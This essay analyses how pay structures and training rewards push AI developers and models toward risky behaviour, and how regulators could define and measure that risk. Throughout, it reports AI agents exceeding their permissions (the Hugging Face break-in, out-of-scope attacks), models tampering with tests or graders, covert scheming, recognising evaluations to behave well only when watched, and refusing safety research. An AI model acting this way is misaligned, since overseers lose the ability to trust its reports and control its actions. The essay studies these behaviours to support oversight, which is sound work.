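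OpenAI required staff to hold their shares for at least two years before the October sale. That delays the first payout, but the two years do not restart with each risky decision, so an employee with shares already held for two years could approve a release in September and sell in October. Bebchuk saw the same weakness in rules for long-serving bank executives and suggested also limiting how much of their holdings they can sell in any year, for instance to 10%. The sales give staff a motive to favour releases that raise the share price quickly, though they are not evidence that anyone at OpenAI has acted on that motive.

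### How competition for staff spreads risky pay

A cautious developer could make its staff wait longer for their pay, but they might leave for a company that pays sooner. Sepe and Whitehead (2015) argue in *Paying for Risk* that this happened in banking, and that regulators focused too much on chief executives. When a trader takes a hidden risk and profits rise, she gets a large bonus and offers from other banks. Those banks can't tell whether she was skilful or reckless because the losses haven't appeared yet, and she may have moved by the time they do. A bank that adjusts pay for risk then loses its apparent stars to banks that don't, and comes under pressure to reward short-term profits even if its executives want to be careful.

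Sepe and Whitehead illustrate the temptation with JPMorgan, which bought mortgages before the crisis and packaged them for investors. Its bankers knew that some of the loans were substandard. If they had rejected too many, the lenders would have gone to other banks, and the bankers were judged on profit. By one count, 27% of the loans were substandard, and the bankers accepted about half of those. Sepe and Whitehead also report broader evidence that from 2003 to 2006 banks tied the pay of staff below executive level largely to short-term results, and that this pay was associated with greater risk and with lower bank value during the crisis.

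AI developers compete at least as fiercely for staff. Mint reports that Meta offered some top researchers packages worth $300 million in 2025, and that OpenAI gave certain staff one-time bonuses that August, some worth millions. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that California, where many of these people work, does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trout adds that employees can credibly threaten to leave, as more than 700 did at OpenAI when its board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023.

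The comparison with traders has limits. A trader's profits are easy to attribute to her, but many people work on a launch, so recklessness does less for one researcher's reputation. A researcher who leaves also remains partly exposed to problems at her old company until she sells her vested shares.

The pressure on an employer with strict pay rules applies better to AI developers. If one developer makes staff hold shares for five years and a competitor requires only two, the employees who most expect trouble have the strongest reason to move to the competitor. No single company can easily fix this, so Sepe and Whitehead want regulators to look at pay across the market. They would also bar new employers from compensating recruits for losses connected with their previous work.

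### Should risk evaluators hold equity?

Some employees judge whether a model is safe to release. If they hold equity, a warning can cost them money. The average seller in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale received about $11 million. If an evaluator with that much equity blocked a launch and the share price fell 5% as a result, they would lose $550,000. A simple proposal is to pay evaluators in cash instead of equity, which would put them in the bottom row of the table.

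One reply is that the potential loss is useful, because a warning is easier to believe from someone who has just given up $550,000 than from someone who lost nothing. Colleagues may also see evaluators who are paid like everyone else as less like outsiders, and may be more willing to accept an expensive decision from them.

Supporters of cash answer that an evaluator's sacrifice should not matter. A company should estimate the risk as objectively as it can, then do what it has already committed to do at that level of risk. If it listens only to people who have sacrificed something, its process is broken. That is true, but the process may well be broken, and pay has to suit companies as they are. Even so, the case for cash seems stronger. Equity makes it harder to decide to give a warning, and the sacrifice adds credibility only if the warning is given and colleagues know how much the evaluator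 stood to lose.

The cost of replacing evaluators' equity with cash is no longer much of an objection. If a developer had 50 evaluators who each received $600,000 of equity a year (both figures are invented), replacing it would cost $30 million a year, less than half of 1% of what OpenAI spent on buying back staff shares in 2026.

Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The people who test a model for dangerous abilities clearly do, but executives decide how to act on the results and may hold far more equity. Paying only the testers in cash might make their reports more honest without changing the executives' incentives. A broad definition costs more and makes it awkward for engineers to move into safety work. Evaluators paid in cash can also still fear losing their jobs, and they keep any shares they already own.

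A more radical alternative is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then give them a huge prize. This would exclude anyone without savings. It would also fail to reward the best warnings, which prevent disasters, because it is very hard to prove that a disaster would otherwise have happened.

### Could developers pay for the damage?

The table assumes that the company cannot pay for the worst outcome. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout, who works for the insurer Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, had argued that this inability to pay was the main distortion in the industry, and was surprised to reach a different conclusion in 2025.

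The test was whether developers could pay $20 billion, which Trout takes to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, since each has net assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions. Several smaller companies, such as Mistral and Cohere, plausibly could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases that might have had to raise money from investors, who could have pulled out instead. These judgments date from mid-2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion, and Anthropic has $131 billion in cash by Mowshowitz's count, so both would probably pass the test now.

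Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no AI company could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe. He compares the possible damage to that of Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He and Trout disagree less than they seem to, because Trout considers a much smaller amount, $20 billion, chosen to avoid guessing how large the liabilities might be.

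Owners' incentive to be cautious depends on how the possible damage compares with the company's value. If the worst outcome is $20 billion of damage, the owners of a $100 billion company bear all of it and have the same reason for caution as everyone else. But a company worth $852 billion, OpenAI's latest valuation in a share sale, might consider a release that would either add $20 billion to its value or cause $16 trillion of damage. Its owners gain on average if the chance of disaster is below 2.3%, while society as a whole gains only if it is below about 0.12%. If the chance is between those figures, even one of the world's most valuable private companies has a reason to take a risk that the public would refuse.

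A developer's high valuation doesn't guarantee that it could compensate the victims of a disaster. The valuation depends largely on expected future profits, and a disaster could destroy both those profits and investors' willingness to put in more money. The prospect of such a huge loss helps to deter the owners, but there might be little left to pay victims.

Insurance can close only a small part of this gap. In the example at the start, a fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be $2 billion, far less than the $8.9 billion charge needed to change the owners' decision. Trout's case for compulsory insurance relies more on what insurers would require in return for cover, such as inspections and safety conditions.

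### Customers, reputation and the race

Developers can lose business over a failure even if no court makes them pay. A chatbot that invents facts is less useful, so the company that solves the problem gains customers. Trout expects competition to deal reasonably well with frequent accidents that hurt customers, and sees little need for compulsory insurance against them.

Customers put much less pressure on a company to prevent a disaster that has never happened. Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority. Competitors can use the results of this research without paying for them, which gives developers another reason to underinvest in it.

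A shared reputation weakens each developer's reason for caution, but it can push a whole industry to act, as it did in American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners realised that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and Trout considers it unusually effective. But they acted after the accident, and with the backing of a federal regulator that could revoke licences.

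Trout concludes that the race for market share matters at least as much as limited liability, and doubts that Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The example at the start can illustrate why. If the company could pay the full $500 billion, its owners would expect to lose $32 billion from the early release and would refuse. But if a competitor were about to release a similar model, and falling behind would cost them $40 billion, they would do better to go ahead. They would make this choice even without stock options, early share sales or any limit on what they pay. A start-up that could lose its investors if growth stalls may not survive falling behind.

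Musk has described this reasoning himself. In remarks that Friedman quotes, he says he held back on AI and humanoid robots for years, then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not."

Some of the pressure to launch may have little to do with money. David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's framework for managing dangerous capabilities and has since left, argues in an essay that the company takes too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next." He mainly blames OpenAI's culture, according to People Matters' summary of the essay. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

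Developers with good intentions can still release a dangerous model. Suppose five developers care only about the public, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 41%. Paying their staff in cash instead of equity would not lower that figure, because the mistake comes from misjudging the model. They could lower it by sharing their test results, or by agreeing not to release a model that the others consider dangerous.

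## Defining inappropriate risk

Developers that shared all their test results would still have to decide how much danger is too much. Section 956 leaves a similar decision, about incentive pay at financial institutions, to regulators. It requires them to prohibit incentive pay that they determine "encourages inappropriate risks", either because the pay is excessive or because it could lead to material financial loss for the institution, but it doesn't define "inappropriate".

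### How bank regulators interpret the phrase

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies*, which four banking agencies adopted in June 2010, shortly before the statute, comes closest to a definition. Under its three tests, incentive pay should balance risk and reward, be compatible with effective controls, and have strong governance behind it, including an active board. A bank fails the balance test if it gives the same bonus to two employees who bring in the same revenue when one of them took much larger risks to get it.

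In 2016 regulators proposed a rule that would make these tests the legal definition, and in 2024 most of them proposed it again. The blog bankregblog (2024) explains that pay would count as encouraging inappropriate risks unless it passed all three. To pass the balance test, a bank would have to adjust awards for, among other things, "inappropriate risks taken", which makes the definition partly circular. The tests mostly describe how a bank should set pay, so a bank could pass them without anyone having stated how much risk is too much.

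The balance test is the easiest to apply to training rewards. Two coding attempts that pass the same software tests should not earn the same reward if one used a password without permission, but an all-or-nothing grader gives both a 1. The controls test also has a counterpart in training. The Federal Reserve warns that employees may weaken a bank's controls, or give false information to its risk managers, to increase their own pay. Similarly, a model can learn to tamper with its tests or monitors if doing so raises its score.

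The ground of excessive pay applies much less well to training rewards. The proposed rule calls pay excessive if it is "unreasonable or disproportionate to the value of the services performed", but a training reward has no meaningful size of its own. Group relative policy optimisation rescales the scores within each group, so rewards of 10 and 0 change the model exactly as much as rewards of 1 and 0. The size of people's pay is also a poor guide to the risks it encourages. A $50,000 bonus for meeting a launch date gives an engineer more reason to hurry than a fixed salary of $5 million.

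### Whose loss counts?

The other ground, material financial loss to the institution, makes more sense for banks than for AI developers. When a bank fails, its losses can reach depositors and the government, so protecting the bank also protects the public. Like Bebchuk and Spamann, the Federal Reserve recognises that shareholders may tolerate too much risk, and it expects banks to do more than align employees' interests with shareholders'.

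An AI developer can stay solvent while the public suffers, for instance if victims can't trace the harm to its model. Even if they can, the developer loses less than they do when the damage is more than it can pay. Conversely, a developer that wastes $2 billion on a failed training run has suffered a material loss but may have hurt nobody except its investors.

A definition for AI therefore has to count external harm, or at least something that predicts it.

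### A harm threshold

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

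A fixed threshold is easy to understand, but any particular number is somewhat arbitrary. An earlier draft required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The "single incident" requirement also excludes harm that builds up slowly. A model that causes 40 deaths in each of ten incidents never crosses the threshold, and neither does a chatbot that slightly harms each of several million users.

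SB 53 uses this definition mainly to determine what developers must assess and report. It does not ban every design that creates a catastrophic risk. A ban would need to be clearer about probability, because a "material" risk could have a probability of one in ten or one in a million.

### A tolerance for severe harm

Adding a maximum probability gives a more complete test. A reward design *d* is inappropriate if

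P(*H* > *L* | *d*) > ε.

A design *d* fails if the chance that *H* exceeds *L* is greater than ε, where *H* is the external harm from the behaviour that training on *d* makes common, *L* is a level of harm such as $1 billion, and ε is the highest acceptable chance. California chose *L* but left ε vague.

The EU has a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers estimate the probability and severity of harm from each major risk, add a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Their estimates can be percentages and sums in euros, or a word such as "moderate". Developers also choose their own criteria for what is acceptable, so they can choose a high tolerance at the start. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they have to set these criteria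 in advance, which stops them from raising their tolerance when a release is near.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California's law and the Code. In it, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm but sets no maximum acceptable probability. The company has sometimes assumed that a model has reached a new level of dangerous capability when it couldn't rule that out.

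Another weakness of the Code for regulating rewards is that developers must define risk levels by what a model can do but can leave out what it tends to do. Two models might be equally capable of stealing a password, but one might have learned from its training reward to steal passwords whenever it gets stuck. A measure of capability alone would put both at the same risk level. One of OpenAI's examples of a dangerous model is one that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so", a description that a model can meet whether or not its training has supplied that incentive.

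A regulator that set ε itself would also have to say what the tolerance applies to. One in 10,000 sounds strict for a single release, but if developers made 1,000 releases at that level of risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5%.

### What the developer would refuse if it paid for everything

Under another definition, a risk is inappropriate if a developer that had to bear the whole loss would refuse to take it. This is a natural way to define gambling with other people's money. It also correctly classifies the early release in the example as inappropriate, because the owners would refuse it if they had to pay for all the damage.

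But the definition can be too strict or too lenient. Suppose a release has an expected benefit of $18 billion for its developer and $40 billion for users, with expected external harm of $50 billion. A developer that paid for all the harm would refuse, because it gets only $18 billion of the benefit, although society would gain $8 billion. Competition causes the opposite error. Owners who expected to lose more by falling behind a competitor than by releasing would go ahead, and the risk would then count as appropriate, even though the release was no less dangerous.

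A regulator can avoid both problems by comparing harm and benefit for everyone. On this cost-benefit test, a design is inappropriate if

E[*H* | *d*] > E[*B* | *d*],

where *B* is the social benefit of the behaviour that the design selects and E means the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. In words, the design fails if its expected external harm is greater than its expected benefit to society.

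The cost-benefit test and the tolerance test can disagree. The table uses invented numbers, with *L* at $1 billion and ε at one in 100,000:

| | Rare disaster | Frequent small losses |
|---|---|---|
| External harm | 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion | Certain, $300 million in total |
| Expected harm | $100 million | $300 million |
| Social benefit | $200 million | $200 million |
| Cost-benefit test | Passes | Fails |
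| Tolerance test | Fails | Passes |

The rare disaster is harder to judge because nobody is likely to know its probability precisely. The design passes the cost-benefit test if the probability is one in 10,000, but if it is one in 1,000, the expected harm rises to $1 billion and the design fails. It fails the tolerance test at either probability, which is a good reason to use a tolerance for the worst outcomes and a cost-benefit comparison for ordinary ones.

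### Reasonable care

A design can pass the cost-benefit test and still be needlessly dangerous. Suppose the developer in the first column could halve the chance of disaster by giving credit for stopping. The change would cost $10 million in lost usefulness but prevent $50 million of expected harm, so a developer that took reasonable care would make it.

Reasonable care, in this sense, means taking any precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Amazon's automatic check for broken tests takes a few minutes of computer time per task, so a developer would struggle to justify skipping it. The case for rewarding a model for stopping is less clear, because too much reward can teach it to give up.

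According to AGORA, the legislature says in SB 53's opening findings that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the law does not make such care a duty.

A standard of care is hard to apply when there are few established practices to compare against, and a whole industry can be careless. It also sets no upper limit on risk, so a developer could take every reasonable step and still impose an enormous risk if nobody has invented an affordable precaution. Safety guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence combines a standard of care with a limit on risk. Unless a risk is already low enough to be broadly acceptable, it must be both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable".

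### Acting beyond authorised scope

A definition based on permissions does not require estimating harm. Under it, a reward design is inappropriate if it makes a model more likely to do things it has no permission to do. In the password example, this happens when the forbidden attempt has a higher expected reward than stopping.

This definition would cover behaviour that a harm threshold misses. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went far beyond their permissions, but obtaining some private data is far less harmful than causing $1 billion of property damage. SB 53 covers models that evade control, but only where the risk could reach its harm threshold. A regulator that waits for harm on that scale would lose the chance to act on smaller warnings.

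An action can be authorised and still be unsafe. An agent that maintains an electricity grid could loosen the safety thresholds without breaking any rules if its permissions covered all of the grid's software. A developer could also comply with a rule against unauthorised behaviour by granting its models broader permissions. Some breaches are trivial, such as opening the wrong folder. Unauthorised behaviour is a good reason to investigate a reward design, but its absence doesn't show that the design is safe.

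### Three hard cases

Developers reward models for breaking into software during tests, partly so that the software's owners can fix the flaws before criminals find them. The permissions definition handles the test well, because it lets the model attack its assigned target but not Hugging Face. However, a model that never leaves its sandbox may still become a powerful tool for criminals. A harm threshold or tolerance covers that risk, and SB 53's definition applies to harm from development as well as deployment. The whole-loss definition might lead a developer to refuse useful work, because most of the benefit goes to the software's owners. Reasonable care would depend on how well the developer had isolated the test and whether it had given agents any credit for stopping.

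The law also needs to distinguish tests from incidents. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count as a critical safety incident, unless it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exception probably wouldn't apply if an agent deceived its developer during a test like ExploitGym, which was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception.

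**Exploration in research.** A developer may give a model extra reward for trying unfamiliar actions, because a model that repeats what already works is unlikely to discover much. Nobody can predict these actions well, so a strict limit on accident risk could block nearly all of them. Showing with 95% confidence that accidents happen in fewer than one in a million trials would take about three million trials without an accident. The cost-benefit test is too easy to pass, because a developer can always claim that a breakthrough might be worth trillions. A developer that had to bear the whole loss from an accident might explore too little, since other people would get much of the value of its discoveries.

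The more useful definitions here are those based on care and permissions, applied to the environment where the model explores. Rewarding new ideas in a chemistry simulation is very different from rewarding them in an automated laboratory that can make the chemicals. A regulator can require the developer to specify which systems a research model may access, even though it can't list every action the model might try.

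A behavior that is harmless in training can do damage in deployment. Suppose a coding agent learns to delete any files that get in its way. This does no harm in training, because the software discards the sandbox after each attempt. In deployment, the same behavior destroys a customer's backups once in every 100,000 tasks.

All five definitions give the wrong answer if the regulator looks only at training. In training, the external harm is zero, the developer has nothing to pay for, no further precaution seems necessary, and the agent has permission to delete the files. The regulator has to count harm wherever the developer can foresee that the model will run. The EU's Code takes this approach, and its signatories recognise that they should consider other software that people may build the model into.

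Bank regulators also had to decide how to treat controls when assessing risk. A bank deciding whose pay to review must count the full risk of an employee's work, even if controls reduce that risk. The Federal Reserve gives the example of staff who arrange complex financial deals, whose pay needs review even if an independent risk team must approve every deal. By the same logic, a sandbox should not exempt a reward design from review. But the regulator should consider the sandbox when deciding whether to forbid the design, because many useful agents would be dangerous without controls. The European Commission's chapter calls for both assessments, one with safeguards in place and one that brings out the model's full capabilities.

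### Intention, foreseeable effect and actual effect

Each definition also needs a rule for when the developer is responsible for the risk. If the law required intention, a regulator would have to prove that someone chose the reward to produce the dangerous behaviour, probably from emails, design documents or testimony. Intention would be a fair basis for severe penalties, but requiring it would exclude almost every case in the preceding sections. Reward hacking is unintended by definition, and OpenAI did not intend its spreadsheet task to be impossible.

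Proving what a model intended would be harder still. SB 53 covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, and these crimes usually depend on a state of mind. The definition is workable if courts look only at the conduct. If they also had to establish the model's purpose, they would face the same difficulty Højmark and colleagues had in working out whether a model was following its grader.

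To show that an effect was foreseeable, a regulator would have to prove that a competent developer could have predicted the behaviour and the harm when choosing the reward. Evidence could include earlier incidents, published experiments and the developer's own tests. Since July 2026, for example, a developer would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected trouble from a reward that gives no credit for stopping. The standard has to be what a competent developer could have foreseen, because a standard based on what the developer actually foresaw would discourage testing.

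Which risks a law covers depends heavily on how likely the harm must be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts California's "foreseeable and material risk" with New York's RAISE Act as then proposed, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A 10% chance of $500 billion in damage is foreseeable but, on an ordinary reading, not probable.

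A rule based on actual effect would require proof that harm happened and that the reward helped to cause it. The regulator wouldn't have to defend a forecast, but proving the cause could be very difficult. Even OpenAI, which holds the training records, was tentative about whether its training had contributed to the Hugging Face incident. Firmer proof might require training a second model with a different reward, which would be expensive for a frontier model. Enforcement would also depend on luck. If a reckless release has a 90% chance of going well, about nine out of ten developers who take that risk will never face a case.

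A regulator could reduce these problems by looking for an effect on behaviour instead of waiting for harm. It would still need good tests to show that training with a particular reward made the model more likely to take dangerous or forbidden actions.

Foreseeable effect seems the best general standard, supported by evidence of how the trained model behaves. The law could state it as a broad principle or as specific rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that rules are easier to enforce but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting mainly with principles and close oversight, then adding rules as regulators learn more. One rule already specific enough to consider is that a model in training should not earn more reward on average by breaking its permissions than by stopping. Other judgments, such as whether a research model's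 exploration is worth the risk, would have to be left to principles for now. The paper warns that principles cost more to enforce. The regulator would also be arguing about probabilities with a company that holds most of the evidence.

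## Measuring whether a reward design encourages risk

A regulator can examine four sources of evidence about a reward design: the grader and its tasks, records of the model's behaviour in training, a comparison model trained with a different reward, and the behaviour of the finished model. Reading a grader takes little effort and can happen before training starts. Tests of the finished model give more direct evidence of harm, but they rarely show which reward produced the behaviour.

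### Reading the grader and the tasks

An inspector needs the grader's code, a working copy of the tasks and a list of what the model may do in each. In the password example, the penalty for getting caught and the credit for stopping are numbers in the code, but the inspector has to estimate the chances of success and detection by trying the forbidden route. Suppose she tries it 20 times and the grader catches 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of detection runs from about 30% to 70%. If the forbidden route works 30% of the time, the smallest penalty that makes stopping score better could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.70.

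An inspector can also try to cheat in more general ways, such as editing the tests or searching the machine for a reference answer. If a cheat earns full marks, the scoring has a flaw, which the developer can fix before a model learns to exploit it. Failing to find a cheat is much weaker evidence that the scoring is sound, because a model in training makes far more attempts than an inspector can and may be better at hacking.

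Inspecting a grader by reading it works badly when the grader is a model. The inspector can read the developer's instructions to the model, but she can't predict from its weights which answers will score highly. She has to check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

### Can mathematics certify a grader?

A regulator might hope to skip this search by proving that nobody can exploit the grader. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, showed that such a proof is almost never available. They compare a proxy, the reward used in training, with a true reward that scores what people actually want. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

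*J*_proxy(π′) > *J*_proxy(π) but *J*_true(π′) < *J*_true(π),

where *J* is a policy's expected total reward. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes things worse.

The theorem covers all stochastic policies, which can mix actions in any proportions. Over this set, a proxy cannot be hacked only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

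An invented example shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose a permitted fix is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and a fix that uses a forbidden password is worth −5. The developer's grader scores them 1, 0 and −4. One model always stops, so it gets 0 on both measures. Another makes a permitted fix 82% of the time and uses the password the other 18%. The grader gives it an average of 0.82 − 0.72 = +0.10, but its true value is 0.82 − 0.90 = −0.08. Training on this grader would favour the second model, even though the grader ranks the three acts correctly.

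A certificate that a grader is "unhackable" would therefore be false for nearly every grader in use. But the theorem only proves that a bad exchange exists. Training may never lead to it, and the loss may be small, as it is here. The theorem also doesn't apply to a finite list of policies. A regulator could take ten snapshots of a model, check that the ones with higher scores also behave better, and legitimately certify the grader for those ten. The developer would have to repeat the check after any further training.

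Measures of the distance between two rewards might support a different certificate, that the loss from using the proxy is small. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced one called EPIC in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It first removes differences that don't affect which policy is best, such as a bonus for early progress that the grader later takes back. It then scores a sample of steps with both rewards and finds the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores. The distance is

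*D* = √((1 − ρ) / 2),

which is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly and 1 for exact opposites.

With equal numbers of the three acts in the sample, the nearly right grader is about 0.02 from the true reward. A cruder grader that gives 1 for any fix, permitted or not, is 0.82 away. However, the distance depends heavily on how many forbidden fixes the sample contains. In this table, permitted fixes and stops make up the rest in equal numbers:

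| Forbidden fixes in the sample | Distance between the cruder grader and the true reward |
|---|---|
| One third | 0.82 |
| 1% | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 0.18 |

A regulator who sampled ordinary work, where forbidden fixes are rare, would rate the cruder grader as fairly good. But a model trained with that grader would still get as much reward for using the password as for honest work.

Wulfe and colleagues (2022) noticed that EPIC can compare rewards on steps that could never happen, and used a model of the environment to avoid this. Skalse and colleagues (2023) proposed STARC, a family of measures that give upper and lower bounds on the worst loss from optimising one reward instead of the other. All these methods need a second reward for comparison, and nobody can write down the true reward for a coding agent. They would be more useful for checking how much a developer had changed a grader since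 the last inspection.

### Sampling training episodes

Training records show what the model did when it had the chance to exploit the grader. An inspector needs transcripts of the episodes (individual attempts at a task), the rewards they earned, and enough information about permissions to recognise a breach. Reasoning traces help too. She can use a random sample of episodes to estimate how common reward hacking was and trace examples to particular tasks.

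She can also measure the incentive directly by comparing, for each task, the average reward of attempts that broke the rules with the average reward of attempts that didn't. If the attempts that broke the rules averaged 0.4 and the others averaged 0.1, training was encouraging the model to break the rules on that task, whatever the designers intended.

A sample with no exploits is weaker evidence than it looks. If a fraction *p* of all episodes contain an exploit, the chance that *n* independent episodes contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample cannot exclude with 95% confidence:

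*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If no exploits appear in n independent episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the exploit rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 3,000 clean episodes, the exploit rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which is 10,000 episodes with exploits in a run of 10 million.

Those 10,000 could have a large effect. In group relative policy optimisation, if only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65, whereas if two succeed, each gets +1.73. Training therefore reinforces a trick most strongly when nothing else works.

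The bound also relies on optimistic assumptions. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of exploits, the bound rises to nearly 17,000 exploits in the run. If the 3,000 episodes are ten attempts at each of 300 tasks, and exploits depend entirely on flaws in the tasks, the inspector effectively has 300 observations and can exclude only rates above 1%. A sample from the first week of training is also a poor guide to the last week, because successful exploits become more common as the model learns.

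An inspector would find more exploits by starting with suspicious episodes, such as one with a perfect score on a task that every other attempt failed. But the 3/*n* bound requires a random sample, so she would also need to read episodes chosen at random.

AI reviewers can read far more transcripts than people can, but they are not yet reliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

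METR may face the same difficulty in a new assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz quotes the terms on his blog, thezvi. They let METR sample snapshots, episodes and monitoring records from that run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR proposed a broader survey.

### Training with and without the reward

A large sample of exploits doesn't prove that a particular reward caused them, since the model could have learned the behaviour in earlier training. A controlled comparison is better evidence. The developer trains two copies of the same model snapshot on the same tasks, one with the existing reward and one with a changed reward, such as one that adds credit for stopping. Both copies then take the same tests, and the difference in their behaviour estimates the effect of changing the reward.

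Comparing copies of a model trained with different rewards requires the original training data, a lot of computing power and many tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 1% and a 2% rate of rule-breaking, a developer would need about 2,300 test runs for each copy. Training also involves chance, so a careful developer would train several copies with each reward. Using a small model would take less computing power, but the results may not carry over, because a more capable model can find exploits that the small one couldn't.

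Comparing snapshots from a single training run takes less compute, and Højmark and colleagues used it to show that reward-seeking grew as o3 trained. Its weakness is that the snapshots also differ in everything else the model learned between them.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a comparison of models before and after training them to follow a written rule against covert actions, such as lying or deliberately underperforming. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the tests covered more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. Deceptive actions increased again when the researchers trained a model further for performance alone, which is the kind of effect a regulator would want to detect.

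The improvement is hard to interpret, though, because the training also made the models more likely to reason that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed this reasoning and decreased when they added it. Some of the fall to 0.4% may therefore have occurred because the models expected a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* adds that the results depend on researchers being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

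### Testing whether a finished model stays within its scope

A tester can give the finished model a task, written limits on what it may touch, and a tempting route outside those limits. The tester then measures the share of runs in which the model exceeds them. This requires access to the model, preferably without filters that would hide its behaviour, and a simulation realistic enough to be worth attacking.

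The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported rates of this kind in September 2026. It ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in a simulation with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its assigned scope in a substantial minority of runs, more often than an earlier OpenAI model did.

Out-of-scope rates measure conduct, so a regulator can use them without seeing the grader. But a higher rate does not establish that the newer model was trained with a worse reward. The newer model may be better at completing attacks that the older one would have attempted but failed to complete. Counting attempts separately from successes would help distinguish these explanations.

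A low rate can also hide other problems. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of Anthropic's models often refused to do the research at all. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests missed and that appeared only when staff began using a model trained for long tasks. The company paused access and built new tests in response.

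### When models recognise tests

Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but exceeds its scope at a rate *r* whenever it thinks the work is real. The tester will find

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *r*.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests, a measured misbehaviour rate of 2% means a rate of 10% in real use. If it recognises every test, the measured rate is zero regardless of how it behaves in real use.

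In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports evaluation awareness rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. In May 2026, Apollo Research found its highest rate so far in Meta's Muse Spark (*Scheming research*).

Taken at face value, 20.6% would only raise a measured 2% to about 2.5%. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Tests built to tempt a model may also be the easiest to recognise, because real work seldom offers such convenient opportunities to misbehave.

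The measured rate can also be too high, because a model that believes it is in a simulation might attack more freely when nothing real seems to be at stake. A regulator therefore can't treat the rate as a minimum and adjust it upwards. The regulator should check it against records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Apollo's assessment inside OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted outside evaluators to work at AI developers with the same access as employees. On November 16, 2026, it announced a more limited version of this arrangement with OpenAI.

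Six Apollo Research staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. One of their four questions is "whether training incentivizes subversion". The others are whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

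OpenAI announced the agreement the same day in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In the text that thezvi quotes, the questions appear as hypotheses for Apollo to test, beginning with "Training did not incentivize subversion." Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the remaining questions. Neither had appeared by late November 2026.

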